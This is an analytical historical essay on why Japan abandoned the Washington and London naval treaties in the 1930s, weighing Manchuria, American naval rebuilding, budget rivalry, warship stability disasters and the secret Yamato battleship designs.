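The most serious problem with the argument is that fleet officers had rejected the ratio for ten years before the invasion. Kato Kanji was already demanding 70 percent in 1921. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Japan ratified the 1930 treaty on 2 October 1930, after a bitter dispute over whether the government had usurped the Emperor's authority over the armed forces. Ratification came eleven months before the Kwantung Army invaded Manchuria.

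Japan's demand grew from 70 percent to parity after it conquered Manchuria. But at Geneva in 1932, after the conquest and Stimson's warning, it still asked for less than parity in battleships and heavy cruisers. If fear of interference had produced the claim to parity, Japan should have made it then. The demand rose to parity between then and 1934. Japan left the League in that period, but the United States also began rebuilding its fleet, and the treaty's opponents gained control of the Japanese navy.

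A defender of the realist case could reply that expansion changed the enemy Japan had to plan for. The 70 percent standard assumed a war against the United States alone, but after 1931 Britain and the United States might act together. The 5:5:3 ratio gave Japan 30 percent of their combined capital ship tonnage. The 70 percent standard would have given it 35 percent, and three equal fleets would have given it 50 percent. This would explain why officers stopped being satisfied with 70 percent, but the argument assumes that Britain would send its whole fleet to Asia, which it could not safely do.

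### The army's enemy and the finance ministry's objections

If expansion on the mainland had driven Japan out of the treaties, the army would probably have led the campaign to leave. Araki supported the navy, but he resigned as war minister in January 1934, and the army's main concern was the Soviet Union. American diplomats spent much of that spring reporting on the chances of a Soviet-Japanese war. Japan needed troops, aircraft and peace in the Pacific for such a war. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, some generals, as well as diplomats, warned the admirals against provoking foreign hostility and an arms race.

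The services were also competing for the same money:

| | Army | Navy | Both as share of total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for 1934–35 | 450 million yen | 488 million yen | 44 percent |
| Budget agreed in November 1935 | £36 million | £40 million | 48 percent |

The first row comes from Time and the second from *JAPANESE BUDGET* (1935) in the Otago Daily Times, a New Zealand newspaper that converted the sums into pounds. The navy got more than the army in both rows. To keep its share, it needed an enemy that the army could not fight, and the United States was the obvious one. The finance ministry could also hold the navy to the treaty limits. The navy therefore had reasons to want the treaties gone whatever happened in China.

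Finance ministers tried to slow all this down. In September 1933 the minister conceded that defence must come first in the budget and financial reform must wait, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *JAPAN'S BUDGET* (1933). In December Takahashi nearly resigned over the services' demands. He stayed after the cabinet agreed to give the services another 15 million yen, according to the press report *JAPANESE BUDGET*.

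Takahashi's successor as finance minister, Fujii Sadanobu, resigned in November 1934, officially because of illness. The newspaper article *Japan's Armaments and Finance* blamed the military budget. The army had asked for 246 million yen in new spending and the navy for 249 million. Fujii's ministry cut these to 130 million and 170 million, and at the end of October, as Japan's delegates in London were presenting the common upper limit, both services were rejecting the cuts. A year later, with Takahashi back in office, ministers argued all night over the budget nine days before the London conference opened.

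Takahashi had also opposed an independent Japanese policy in China during the First World War. According to an essay from the University of Pittsburgh, he thought it alienated China, with which Japan should cooperate economically, and endangered relations with Britain and America. Wakatsuki Reijiro, the former prime minister who had led Japan's delegation in 1930, warned in October 1933 that a failed naval conference would start an arms race with the United States disastrous for Japan, as the Evening Post's *ATTITUDE OF JAPAN* (1933) reported. Men concerned with national resources could see that expansion in Asia was a reason to keep the treaties, since a mainland empire was expensive enough without a naval race.

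### What expansion added

Expansion nevertheless made Japan less willing to accept limits of any kind. On 3 July 1934, prompted by the naval talks, Hirota proposed a non-aggression pact between Japan, Britain and the United States. The British were interested, but Hirota instructed Matsudaira to make sure the pact did not restrict Japan's position in East Asia, and nothing came of it. Hattori concludes that Hirota would not let his own pact limit Japanese policy in China. Hirota was among the more conciliatory members of the government, so officers who cared less about Western goodwill had even less reason to compromise.

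Leaving the League did not commit Japan to leaving the naval treaties. In his rescript on the withdrawal, the Emperor said that Japan did not mean to isolate itself, and Hirota made following the rescript a condition of becoming foreign minister in September 1933. He later told the Diet that the withdrawal had been unfortunate.

The conquest of Manchuria probably mattered as much for its effect on the other powers as for its effect on Japan. On 19 May 1934, Hull told Saito that people around the world held Japan and Germany chiefly responsible for the talk of rearmament. Before 1931, an American negotiator could treat Japan's request for a better ratio as a dispute about home defence. After Manchuria, the same request looked like preparation for another conquest, and the larger fleet Japan now wanted was even harder to concede.

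## American rebuilding and the security dilemma

The second realist explanation is that Japan left because the United States had begun to rebuild its fleet. After a decade of building very little, the Americans funded 32 warships in June 1933 and authorised about a hundred more in March 1934. Japan's navy was about to lose an advantage that the treaties had never guaranteed.

That advantage came from the gap between treaty strength, the tonnage a navy was allowed, and built strength, the tonnage it had. Built strength usually counts only "underage" ships, those still within the service life the treaties set for their type. A navy could replace a ship once it passed that age. Japan kept close to its allowance, while the United States fell far short of its own.

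Walsh (1944), who chaired the Senate's naval committee, gives one measure of the difference in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, a history he wrote for Congress. Between the Washington conference and January 1929, Japan laid down or funded 125 naval vessels, Britain 74 and the United States 11, excluding small river gunboats. These are counts of ships, not tonnage, and they somewhat overstate Japan's advantage because the United States still had many wartime destroyers. But those destroyers were ageing, and Congress was not funding new ones.

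The treaty limited Japan to 60 percent of the American tonnage in aircraft carriers, or 81,000 tons against 135,000. Before 1933, however, the United States had provided for only 81,000 tons, according to an article defending American policy (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938). Japan could therefore have matched the American carrier force by building up to its own limit.

American rebuilding also affected Japan's bargaining position. If the 1935 conference started from existing fleets, Japan could claim near equality in every type of ship except battleships, but each new American ship would weaken that claim.

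### The American and Japanese programmes

Roosevelt's first naval building programme came out of unemployment relief. In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act to create jobs through public works, which included warships. On 16 June Roosevelt's *Executive Order 6174* (1933) allotted the navy up to $238 million for ships that conformed to the London treaty. Navy Secretary Claude Swanson had announced the plan the day before and justified it by the jobs it would create. Papers Past's *United States Navy* reports his claim that 85 percent of spending on shipbuilding went to labour.

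Accounts differ on how many ships the money bought. Walsh's official history gives 32, and the 1938 article names all of them: two carriers, four cruisers, twenty destroyers, four submarines and two gunboats. The later essay from the U.S. Naval Institute mentions only three cruisers. Some newspapers in 1933 reported 37 ships, a figure that comes from the contracts the Navy Department awarded on 3 August, which Marine Review's *Naval Shipbuilding Program Contracts Awarded* (1933) lists. Those contracts also covered five ships that Congress had approved earlier, which a trade report in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes identifies as a cruiser authorised in 1929 and four large destroyers authorised in 1916.

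The second American measure was the Vinson-Trammell Act, which Roosevelt signed on 27 March 1934. The law (U.S. Congress, *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy*, 1934) set the size of the American fleet at the treaty limits. It authorised one more carrier and enough destroyers and submarines to reach those limits, and let the president replace other ships as they reached the age at which the treaties allowed replacement.

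The Act appropriated no money, though the Evening Star's *American Navy* (1934) mistakenly reported that it provided $470 million. In his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, Roosevelt (1934) stressed that the Act did not order any ships and that future Congresses would decide whether to fund construction. The House naval committee had estimated the cost at about $380 million.

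Japan had two building programmes of its own, which it called replenishment programmes. The first began in 1931 and included 8,500-ton cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each. It also planned to enlarge the navy's air arm, which the treaties did not limit, from 17 squadrons to 29 by 1937, according to the Rotorua Morning Post (1933). The navy drew up the second programme in 1933 and began it in 1934. The third row below is based on The Press' *Japan's Navy* (1933), which lists what the naval staff wanted that July.

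| Programme | Main ships | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, from 1931 | Four 8,500-ton cruisers, with smaller ships and aircraft | |
| United States, June 1933 | 2 carriers, 4 cruisers, 20 destroyers, 4 submarines, 2 gunboats | $238 million |
| Japan, planned 1933, begun 1934 | 2 carriers, 2 cruisers, 14 destroyers, 6 submarines, 8 torpedo boats, 1 minelayer | 440 million yen |
| United States, March 1934 | 15,000 tons of carriers, 99,200 of destroyers, 35,530 of submarines | None until later Congresses voted it |

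Japan's second programme added 56,600 tons of carriers, cruisers and destroyers, while the American programme of 1933 added about 110,000 tons of the same types. Japan was therefore adding roughly half as much tonnage as the United States even before the Vinson-Trammell Act, and its relative strength would fall unless it built much more.

### How far Japan's ratio would fall

The effect was largest in destroyers. The Act's figure of 99,200 tons was the American allowance of 150,000 tons minus the tonnage of modern destroyers already built or on order. Those destroyers totaled 50,800 tons, which equals the combined tonnage of the twenty destroyers of 1933 and the four large ones and eight others ordered a little earlier. Almost every American destroyer that would still be underage in the mid-1930s was therefore new or unfinished.

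Suppose Japan kept exactly its allowance of 105,500 tons of modern destroyers. The 1938 article lists each later group of American destroyers by tonnage, so it is possible to follow Japan's share as Congress paid for them:

| American destroyers funded | American total (tons) | Japan as share of United States |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the 1933 programme | 50,800 | 208 percent |
| 14 more in 1934 | 72,500 | 146 percent |
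| 15 more in 1935 | 96,000 | 110 percent |
| 12 more in 1936 | 114,000 | 93 percent |
| 8 more in 1937 | 126,960 | 83 percent |
| Full treaty allowance | 150,000 | 70 percent |

Japan would have gone from twice the American tonnage to 70 percent of it without either country exceeding a limit. The figures exaggerate Japan's early lead because they leave out the old American destroyers, many of which could still fight. Opponents of the Vinson bill in Congress made the same point. The ships took two years or more to build, so each row describes the fleet some time after the money was voted.

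The carrier ratio would have fallen too. The two carriers of 1933 brought the American total to about 120,000 tons, which cut the ratio Japan could reach from 100 percent to 68. The carrier in the 1934 Act would cut it to the treaty's 60. A report from Tokyo in the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Building* (1933) said the Japanese saw the American carriers as "a special menace". Battleships were different because Japan was already at about 60 percent and no power could replace one before the end of 1936.

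### The "crisis of 1935–36"

From 1933, Japanese officers and newspapers warned of a "crisis of 1935–36". The phrase referred to several events: Japan's withdrawal from the League would take effect in March 1935, the naval conference was due the same year, and the naval treaties could end in December 1936. Army leaders used similar language about the Soviet Union's growing strength.

The American ships fitted this calendar. Marine Review gives the delivery times that private shipyards promised in August 1933: 24 to 27 months for the submarines, 26 to 30 for the smaller destroyers and 36 to 40 for the carriers. The first ships would therefore arrive in the second half of 1935 and the last at about the end of 1936.

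But Japan's position would not be at its worst in 1935 and 1936. On the assumptions in the table, Japan would still have had more modern destroyers than the United States at the end of 1936. Its ratio in heavy cruisers would be about 72 percent in 1935 and would not fall to 60 percent until 1938. Japan's relative strength would begin to fall in 1935 and 1936, so those years were a better time to bargain than later ones would be. The slogan was a few years early as a forecast of military danger, but it was useful to a navy that wanted money and a new treaty policy immediately.

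### Who was reacting to whom

A security dilemma requires two countries that would both be content with safety. *Pacific Confrontations* (Clark 2016), an undergraduate thesis, borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's distinction between security-seeking states and "greedy" ones, which want more than their safety requires. If one side is greedy, its rival is right to fear it. In 1933, neither the American nor the Japanese government could be sure which kind of state it faced, and each had evidence that the other had moved first.

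Cruiser building illustrates the security dilemma. Hansard (1933), the record of the British Parliament, contains the account the government gave that November. Japan had laid down two 8,500-ton, fifteen-gun cruisers in 1931, was laying down two more, and planned another two. The United States had announced four 10,000-ton cruisers, also with fifteen guns. The smaller cruisers Britain had planned would be inferior to both, but the London treaty capped its total cruiser tonnage, so building larger ships would mean building fewer.

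That September, Britain had asked the United States to suspend construction of its large cruisers if Japan would hold back as well. The Americans answered that the treaty allowed the ships and went ahead with them. This was a small chance to slow the competition, and we can't know whether Japan would have taken it.

Both navies presented their programmes as a response to building by other countries. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Naval Programme* (1933) quotes a Japanese naval spokesman who in August 1933 called Japan's building "essentially a protective measure" prompted by other countries' large programmes. Three weeks later, the Otago Daily Times' *The American Navy* (1933) reported complaints from American navy men that Britain and Japan had been building toward their limits for years, and that the American programme would still leave the US fleet below treaty strength.

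These claims were compatible because the two navies measured from different starting points. The Americans saw a shortage because they compared their fleet with the one the 1922 and 1930 treaties allowed, while the Japanese saw a large increase because they compared the next American fleet with the existing one. The treaties set limits but did not require anyone to build up to them, so Japan had spent years planning against an American fleet much smaller than the legal one.

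The 1938 article concluded that the United States had taken no part in a naval race, since by June 1939 it would have provided for only 69 percent of its permitted tonnage. This figure is misleading because it counts most American battleships as missing when they had passed their treaty age but were still in service. For all other types of ship, the same data give 90 percent. The author was writing while Congress was considering a bill for a larger navy, and so had a reason to make the existing programme look modest.

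### What the dates show

The two American measures fit the Japanese record differently. On 17 June 1933, two days after Swanson's announcement, a report from Tokyo said that Japan had adopted its 440 million yen plan "in response to the American naval plans". Two days is too short to design a three-year programme, and Japan had already announced one carrier, one light cruiser, seven destroyers and six submarines in January 1933, before Roosevelt took office. In July it added another carrier, another light cruiser and seven more destroyers. American building can therefore explain about half of the main ships in the second replenishment programme, and the Japanese navy may have wanted those ships anyway.

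The demand for parity also grew after the 1933 programme. In September, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Pacific Supremacy* (1933), the Daily Express of London still described Japan as asking for a 10-10-7 ratio, and called this the second act in a struggle that Roosevelt's naval spending had begun. By the end of that autumn, War Minister Araki had called for parity and Ishikawa had drafted his secret plan to end the Washington treaty. This sequence fits the security dilemma better than an explanation based on Manchuria, which Japan had conquered more than a year earlier.

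The Vinson-Trammell Act came too late to have started Japan's move against the treaties. Ishikawa's plan preceded it by five months. Hirota questioned the ratio in a speech to the Diet on 31 January 1934, eight weeks before Roosevelt signed the Act and within hours of the House vote in Washington. The bill was already public and may have influenced him, but Kato Kanji and his allies in the navy had fought the ratio throughout the 1920s, when the United States was building almost nothing.

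The Act did change the argument for leaving. The Press reported that Japan's second programme was meant to fill its allowance under the London treaty. Japan could therefore respond to the American ships of 1933 within the treaty, but it would then have no room left under its limits. Senators heard in March 1934 that, without new ships, the United States would be 102 vessels short of its limits at the end of 1936, while Japan would be at full strength. If both countries stayed in the treaties, only the American fleet could still grow much, and a Japanese officer who feared that growth could argue that the treaty prevented Japan from responding.

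But leaving the treaties removed the limit on the American fleet as well as the Japanese one. A government worried mainly about American shipbuilding should have valued that limit. Section 4 of the Act also let the president suspend authorised ships if a new agreement set lower limits, except for ships already under construction when the Act passed. When Roosevelt signed it, he said he hoped the 1935 conference would agree to further reductions. Japan gave up the treaties' protection when it gave notice, and Congress passed laws in 1938 and 1940 that took the American fleet far beyond the old limits.

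Japan did want to restrain American building, but on different terms. A telegram in U.S. State Department files records a Japanese hope that no power would increase the total tonnage it had on 1 January 1937. Such a freeze would have made each navy's existing tonnage its legal limit. The United States could have finished its later ships only by scrapping old ones, and Japan would have kept more of its advantage than the treaty ratio allowed. The proportional cut the Americans proposed in London would have left Japan at 60 percent, which Japanese planners thought too weak whatever the size of the fleets. Japan's refusal of that cut is therefore poor evidence that it did not fear the American fleet.

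American diplomats drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. One despatch that the State Department published blamed the demand for parity on American weakness, arguing that the depression, pacifist statements and the failure to act over Manchuria had persuaded the Japanese that they could get an equal navy. Another, from 1935, warned the department that Japanese chauvinists might want to delay a settlement in the hope that Congress would cut the building programme. Its writer recommended building to full treaty strength and making it obvious that the United States would keep the ratio at any cost.

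Japan's demands rose after the Americans began to build. If American weakness had been the main cause, they should have been highest in 1932, when the American navy was neglected and Japan had just taken Manchuria unopposed. The diplomats' account does help explain why Japan would give up a treaty that limited a richer rival, since some Japanese officers expected American politics to limit the American fleet anyway. That expectation made it easier to dismiss the Vinson-Trammell Act as a plan for ships that might never be built, because Congress still had to fund them each year.

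The Act may still have been useful to opponents of the treaties in Tokyo. Six weeks after Roosevelt signed it, Navy Minister Osumi gave a speech that called for freedom from the treaties and complained that other powers were arming in the Far East.

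## Ship design: Japanese ships that strained the limits and the plan for the Yamato class

Once Japan had filled its tonnage allowance, it could strengthen its fleet only by getting more fighting power out of each ton. The navy had been trying to do this since the 1920s. Its planners accepted that the Americans would have more ships, so they wanted every Japanese ship to outfight the American ship it was likely to meet. This doctrine of qualitative superiority produced some dangerously unstable ships in the early 1930s and then the largest battleships ever built. The doctrine may have led Japan to leave the treaties, either because the navy could not build sound ships within their limits or because it wanted battleships that no treaty would allow.

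### More weapons per ton

A ship weighs as much as the water it displaces, so a limit on displacement is a limit on weight. Designers divide that weight among the hull, engines, armour and weapons, so to add guns they have to cut weight elsewhere. Japanese designers saved weight with thinner steel, light alloys and welding, which needs less metal than riveting. Guns and torpedo tubes sit on deck, well above the engines and fuel, so adding them makes a ship top-heavy.

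| Class | Standard displacement (tons) | 5-inch guns | Torpedo tubes | Guns per 1,000 tons | Tubes per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-class destroyer, 1920s | 1,750 | 6 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Hatsuharu-class destroyer, 1931 programme | 1,530 | 5 | 9 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Chidori-class torpedo boat, 1931 programme | 535 | 3 | 4 | 5.6 | 7.5 |

Japan built the Chidori class because the London treaty did not count warships of 600 tons or less. According to the Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a Japanese engineering case study, the navy wanted 1,000-ton destroyers but had no tonnage left for them. It instead built boats under 600 tons to do the same work in coastal waters, and gave them destroyer guns. Their armament made up 22.7 percent of their displacement, according to Navypedia, an online reference on warships.

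Japan used another exemption to build the aircraft carrier Ryujo. The Washington treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less, and Japan began Ryujo in 1929, a year before the London treaty ended that exemption. During construction the navy doubled the number of aircraft it wanted on board to 48. This required a second hangar on top of the first, which left the ship barely stable in rough seas, according to Old Tokyo, a website on prewar Japan.

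Before the war the navy also replaced the 6-inch guns on its 8,500-ton Mogami-class light cruisers with 8-inch guns. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018), an amateur history that draws on naval architect Hiraga Yuzuru's papers, treats the change as part of the original concept. Rearming four of these ships would turn 34,000 tons of light cruisers into heavy ones, raising Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage from 108,400 to 142,400, or from 60 to 79 percent of the American allowance.

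### The capsizing of the Tomozuru

A ship rights itself because its buoyancy shifts toward the low side when it leans, while its weight still acts through the centre of gravity. The horizontal distance between these two forces is the righting lever. If the centre of gravity rises by a height h, the lever at an angle of lean θ shrinks by h × sin θ. At some angle the lever falls to zero, and past that angle the ship turns over.

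When the shipyard weighed Chidori after its launch in April 1933, the boat was 30 tons heavier than planned and its centre of gravity was 30 cm too high. This reduced its righting lever by 15 cm at a heel of 30 degrees. The yard warned naval headquarters. On trials that autumn, Chidori rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew called off the sharper turn they had planned. After several remedies failed, the yard added bulges to the sides of the hull. The boat then passed the full test with a roll of 20 degrees, and the navy accepted it in November.

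Tomozuru, the third boat of the class, entered service on 24 February 1934. Early on 12 March it left Sasebo with its sister boats to practise a night attack. The weather worsened, and they turned back at 3:25 a.m. At 4:12 the other boats lost sight of Tomozuru's signal lamp. Searchers found it floating upside down that afternoon and towed it to port, where rescuers got thirteen men out alive. Three others had escaped by themselves, and a hundred died.

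By 15 March newspapers had guessed the cause. *Grief in Japan* (1934), a report from Tokyo in the Otago Daily Times, blamed a high centre of gravity that had given the boat fighting power and speed at the expense of its balance. An inquiry under Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo reached the same conclusion on 2 April. Tomozuru had carried a full load of torpedoes but little of the fuel or water that would have sat low in the hull and steadied it. That was close to the condition in which the treaties weighed ships. Its centre of gravity was more than 1.3 metres above the waterline, and it would capsize at a heel of less than 50 degrees. The waves came from diagonally behind at nearly the boat's own rolling rhythm, so each one added to its roll.

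The navy reviewed the stability of its whole fleet and rebuilt ships through 1934 and 1935. The rebuilt Chidori boats had 4.7-inch guns instead of 5-inch and two torpedo tubes instead of four. Their speed fell from 30 knots to 28, and their displacement rose to 600 tons.

### The storm of September 1935

On 26 September 1935 part of the fleet ran into a typhoon during manoeuvres about 250 miles east of northern Japan. The waves broke the bows off two Special-class destroyers, Hatsuyuki and Yugiri, and damaged every other ship to some degree. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident*, a companion to the Tomozuru study, describes how plates buckled on the new cruiser Mogami, whose bow shook and made strange noises, and how the submarine tender Taigei rolled 50 degrees. Many sailors died. The navy concealed the disaster and even the weather records.

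Shipbuilders of the time calculated a hull's strength by imagining a wave as long as the ship and one-twentieth as high. For a Special-class destroyer, 115 metres long at the waterline, that meant a wave of about 6 metres. The cruiser Nachi, which was in the storm, recorded waves 100 to 150 metres long and 10 to 15 metres high, or about one-tenth as high as they were long. Waves that steep increased the stress on a Special-class hull by 45 percent amidships and 69 percent near the bow. Each time a ship hung between two crests, the load squeezed its deck. The plates wrinkled, then cracked, and the bow broke off. The designers had saved weight by using thin lengthwise stiffening toward the ends of the hull, and the finished ships were heavier than planned.

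The navy had some warning. In July the deck of another destroyer of the class, Murakumo, had wrinkled in a heavy sea near Tokyo Bay. The officer who investigated doubted that the class should take part in the manoeuvres. His superior, fearing embarrassment, overruled him and had only Murakumo reinforced.

Nomura led the first inquiry, and Yamamoto, back from London, served on it. A second committee under Admiral Kobayashi Seizo reported in April 1936. Shipyards stripped the plating from most of the small ships, strengthened them and went back to rivets for the most heavily loaded parts. They finished most of this work by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938.

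The storm came nine months after Japan gave notice of termination, so it cannot have caused that decision. It came before the walkout of January 1936, but by the time of the walkout Japan had been demanding a common upper limit for over a year.

### Whether the treaties ruled out sound ships

The two engineering studies partly blame the treaties, because limited tonnage led the navy to overload its ships. This explanation fits Tomozuru better than the destroyers that broke in the storm. Japan designed those destroyers, the Special class, in the 1920s, when no treaty limited the number or total tonnage of destroyers, so the navy chose to overload a type it could build freely. Instability was not new either. The Waikato Times' *Japanese Tragedy* (1934) reported that the destroyer Sawarabi had capsized off Formosa in December 1932, drowning 104 men. Sawarabi also dated from the 1920s.

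The treaties may still have played an indirect part. The plan to wear down an approaching American fleet relied on destroyers, so the navy wanted each to carry as many torpedoes as possible. But the navy could have accepted weaker destroyers or built somewhat larger ones.

Tomozuru is a better example of a ship the treaties distorted. The navy's next torpedo boats, with three 4.7-inch guns and three torpedo tubes, needed 840 tons each. That was too big for the exemption, so the eight boats Japan built would have used 6,720 tons of its destroyer allowance, or about 6 percent. Japan could build sound ships within the treaties if it accepted fewer ships or fewer weapons. Both treaties were still in force during the refits of 1934 and 1935.

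An officer who believed in qualitative superiority would have seen those refits as a loss, because the navy had counted on heavier armament to make up for the ratio and now had to remove weapons. Osumi made his case against the treaties five weeks after Nomura's report, and the accident may have strengthened it. The accident cannot have prompted Ishikawa's plan, which was already five months old when Tomozuru capsized.

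### The battleship designs

The navy's answer for battleships was to build much larger ones. According to the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Yamato* (2023), Japan destroyed much of the paperwork on Yamato and its sister Musashi at the end of the war. The design history therefore depends heavily on Hiraga's papers, but according to Warship Projects, Hiraga may have altered or discarded material about his rival Fujimoto Kikuo, the navy's chief designer.

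Both men sketched battleships in 1928 and 1929 within the treaty limit of 35,000 tons. In September 1929 Hiraga also sketched one that ignored the treaty limits, at 62,000 tons with nine guns of about 18 inches. The London treaty then extended the halt on new capital ships, and the navy went back to research on engines, hull shapes and gun arrangements.

Work on the guns began in April 1934. The navy studied an 18.1-inch (46 cm) gun and a 20-inch gun that might later replace it in the same ships. It banned its staff from writing down the 18.1-inch calibre and called the weapon a special type of 41 cm gun, the size Japan already had. Designers also considered a longer barrel that would have added 2,600 metres of range, but decided it wasn't worth the weight, according to NavWeaps.

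In October 1934 the Naval General Staff ordered an official design. It wanted at least eight 18.1-inch guns, a speed of 30 knots and a range of 8,000 nautical miles at 18 knots. The armour had to stop 18.1-inch shells fired from 20 to 35 km away. Over the next two and a half years the designers tried to meet these requirements in a ship that Japanese dockyards could build.

| Date | Design | Standard displacement (tons) | Main guns | Speed (knots) |
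|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1934 | Two early sketches | 50,000 and 67,000 | 18.1-inch | 28 and 31–33 |
| August 1934 | Early sketch | 55,000 | Nine 18.1-inch | 26 |
| March 1935 | A-140 | 69,500 | Nine 18.1-inch | 31 |
| April 1935 | A-140D | 55,000 | Nine 16-inch | 29 |
| August 1935 | A-140K | 50,060 | Eight 18.1-inch | 24 |
| August 1935 | A-140F | 60,350 | Eight 18.1-inch | 27 |
| October 1935 | A-140F4 | 58,260 | Nine 18.1-inch | 27 |
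| March 1937 | A-140F6, the design built | 64,000 | Nine 18.1-inch | 27 |

Navypedia counts 24 designs for the Yamato class in 1934 and 1935, from 49,000 to 68,000 tons. Even the smallest in its table was 43 percent over the treaty limit for a single ship. The designers gave up speed more readily than guns or armour, and they dropped diesel engines at the last minute because those tried in Taigei were unreliable.

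The Tomozuru affair had also affected these designs. Fujimoto, who had designed the ship, lost his post for most of 1934 because of the inquiries. They found the General Staff equally responsible because it had demanded too many weapons. The navy recalled Fujimoto in January 1935, but he died the next day, and Fukuda Keiji, who was close to Hiraga, took over. The General Staff had wanted all the main guns forward of the bridge, but in the autumn of 1935 it accepted Fukuda's more conventional layout.

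### The Panama Canal

Japan could not build as many ships as the United States, but it hoped to build bigger ones. American warships had to use the Panama Canal to move quickly between the Atlantic and Pacific, and its locks could not fit ships wider than about 33 metres. Before settling on the 18.1-inch gun, Japanese designers drew up plans for five battleships with 16-inch guns, each as large as they thought an American ship could be and still fit through the canal.

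A ship's width limits the size of its guns because each heavy turret stands on an armoured cylinder, called a barbette, that extends into the hull. The barbettes for Yamato's triple turrets were 14.7 metres across. Yamato was 38.9 metres wide, which left about 12 metres on each side for armour and for the empty spaces that absorb a torpedo's explosion. A hull 33 metres wide would have left only about 9 metres on each side.

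The locks limited tonnage less strictly, since a ship could be longer. The Naval General Staff thought the Americans might build up to 63,000 tons, but that such a ship would make only 23 knots. The American naval experts cited in Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*, a newspaper report of February 1938, thought the largest useful ship would be much smaller, at 38,000 to 40,000 tons. They expected to use the extra tonnage for speed, with few if any heavier guns. This was close to what the Japanese had assumed.

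But the United States could build ships too wide for the locks, or widen the locks. It ordered five 60,500-ton battleships in 1940, and Popular Science's *How The Panama Canal Changed The Shape Of War* describes an attempt in the 1940s to add a larger set of locks. Fujimoto expected the Americans to respond by moving to 18-inch guns by about 1941, once they learned the size of Japan's, and he wanted to be ready with 20-inch ones. The secret lasted longer than he expected. According to NavWeaps, American naval intelligence still believed in October 1942 that the Yamato-class ships were 35,000 tons with nine 16-inch guns.

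### Yamato and a treaty battleship

Fujimoto's treaty-sized sketch of the late 1920s also had nine guns, but they were 16-inch, so comparing it with Yamato shows what the extra tonnage made possible. Shells of the same shape weigh in proportion to the cube of their diameter, so a 16-inch version of Yamato's 1,460 kg armour-piercing shell would weigh about 1,010 kg.

| | Treaty battleship | Yamato |
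|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement | 35,000 tons | 64,000 tons |
| Weight of one nine-gun salvo | 9.1 tonnes | 13.1 tonnes |
| Ships that fit in Japan's 315,000 tons | 9 | 4 |
| Weight of one salvo from all of them | 82 tonnes | 53 tonnes |

Yamato was 83 percent heavier than an ordinary battleship, but its salvo was only 45 percent heavier. If the treaty had kept Japan's total tonnage and dropped the limit on the size of each ship, four Yamatos would have fired a much lighter combined salvo than nine ordinary battleships. Their advantage was in range and protection, which the navy wanted so that they could hit American ships from distances at which American shells could not get through their armour.

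The giant battleship therefore made little sense as a way to stretch a fixed tonnage allowance, but more sense if both countries could build freely and the United States built more. Japan would then need a few ships that could each beat several opponents, and it could build them only if no treaty limited its battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

### Which came first

| Date | Treaty policy | Battleship design |
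|---|---|---|
| October 1933 | Ishikawa proposes leaving the treaty if Japan's demands fail | |
| April 1934 | | Work starts on the 18.1-inch gun |
| July–August 1934 | | First sketches of 50,000 to 67,000 tons |
| By early September 1934 | The government decides to claim equality and end the Washington treaty | |
| October 1934 | Japan presents its proposal in London | The General Staff orders the official design |
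| December 1934 | Japan gives notice | |
| March 1935 | | First official design, A-140 |

The official design order thus came about a month after the government decided to leave the treaties and about two months before it gave formal notice. Time reported in early December that the Emperor had approved the draft notice and sent it to the Privy Council, so the last formal steps were still under way when design work began. Warship Projects gives Japan's renunciation of the treaties as one reason work on the battleships resumed in 1934, but by its own dates, work on the guns began eight months before the notice.

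That early work, especially on the 18.1-inch gun, is good evidence that part of the navy expected the limits to end or meant to break them. Some design work in 1934 would have been normal even under the treaties, because the halt on new battleships was due to end after 1936 and Japan would then want replacements. But the treaties would not have allowed a replacement to carry an 18.1-inch gun. The navy also had a practical reason to start early, since it did not test-fire the gun until March 1938. Drawings and gun trials cost little compared with a battleship, and they did not commit the government to leaving the treaties.

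In public, Japan was proposing smaller warships. According to Time's summary, the plan Nagano presented at Geneva in 1932 would have abolished aircraft carriers, reduced the size of every type of surface warship and cut the largest naval gun to 14 inches. The Otago Daily Times' *Naval Problems* (1934), commenting on Tokyo's announcement that September, noted that Japan had earlier wanted smaller battleships. In October 1934 Japan's delegates in London proposed to abolish or deeply cut battleships, and the same month the General Staff ordered one of unprecedented size.

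Japan may have made the offer as propaganda, expecting a refusal. But the offer also suited the navy's defensive strategy and would have cost less than a few giant ships. The navy could sincerely have wanted it accepted and prepared Yamato in case it was refused. Either way, the fleet faction had opposed the ratio since 1921, long before these designs, so the wish for giant ships is unlikely to have been the main reason for leaving.

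The Yamato plan probably did help to keep Japan out afterwards. In May 1936 Papers Past's *Naval Expansion* carried a London report that Japan planned a 53,000-ton battleship with 21-inch guns. It noted that this looked strange after Nagano's assurance that Japan mainly wanted smaller ships, and added that other admiralties had also planned ships of up to 57,000 tons. But those governments had just signed a treaty that kept the limit at 35,000 tons. When Britain asked Japan early in 1937 to accept 14-inch guns, the navy had been designing Yamato around 18.1-inch guns for more than two years. It finished the design in March, days before the deadline for Japan's answer.

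## What Japan expected of a world without treaties: Pacific bases and American shipyards

Ending the Washington treaty freed the other navies as well as Japan's. From 1 January 1937 the United States could fortify Guam and build as many battleships as Congress would pay for. Leaving therefore made sense only if Japan expected the Americans to do little of either, or thought it could cope if they did more. Events before 1941 tested this judgement about how Japan would fare without the treaties.

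### What the freeze on bases was worth

In September 1936 Eugene Dooman, a State Department specialist on Japan, read parts of the unpublished minutes of the Washington conference to a meeting of American officials, which Pell recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*. On 2 December 1921 Kato Tomosaburo told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he did not know how to justify a 60 percent ratio at home. He said that news of American fortifications in the Pacific always alarmed the Japanese public. He asked the United States to freeze its bases at Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to do the same on Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima.

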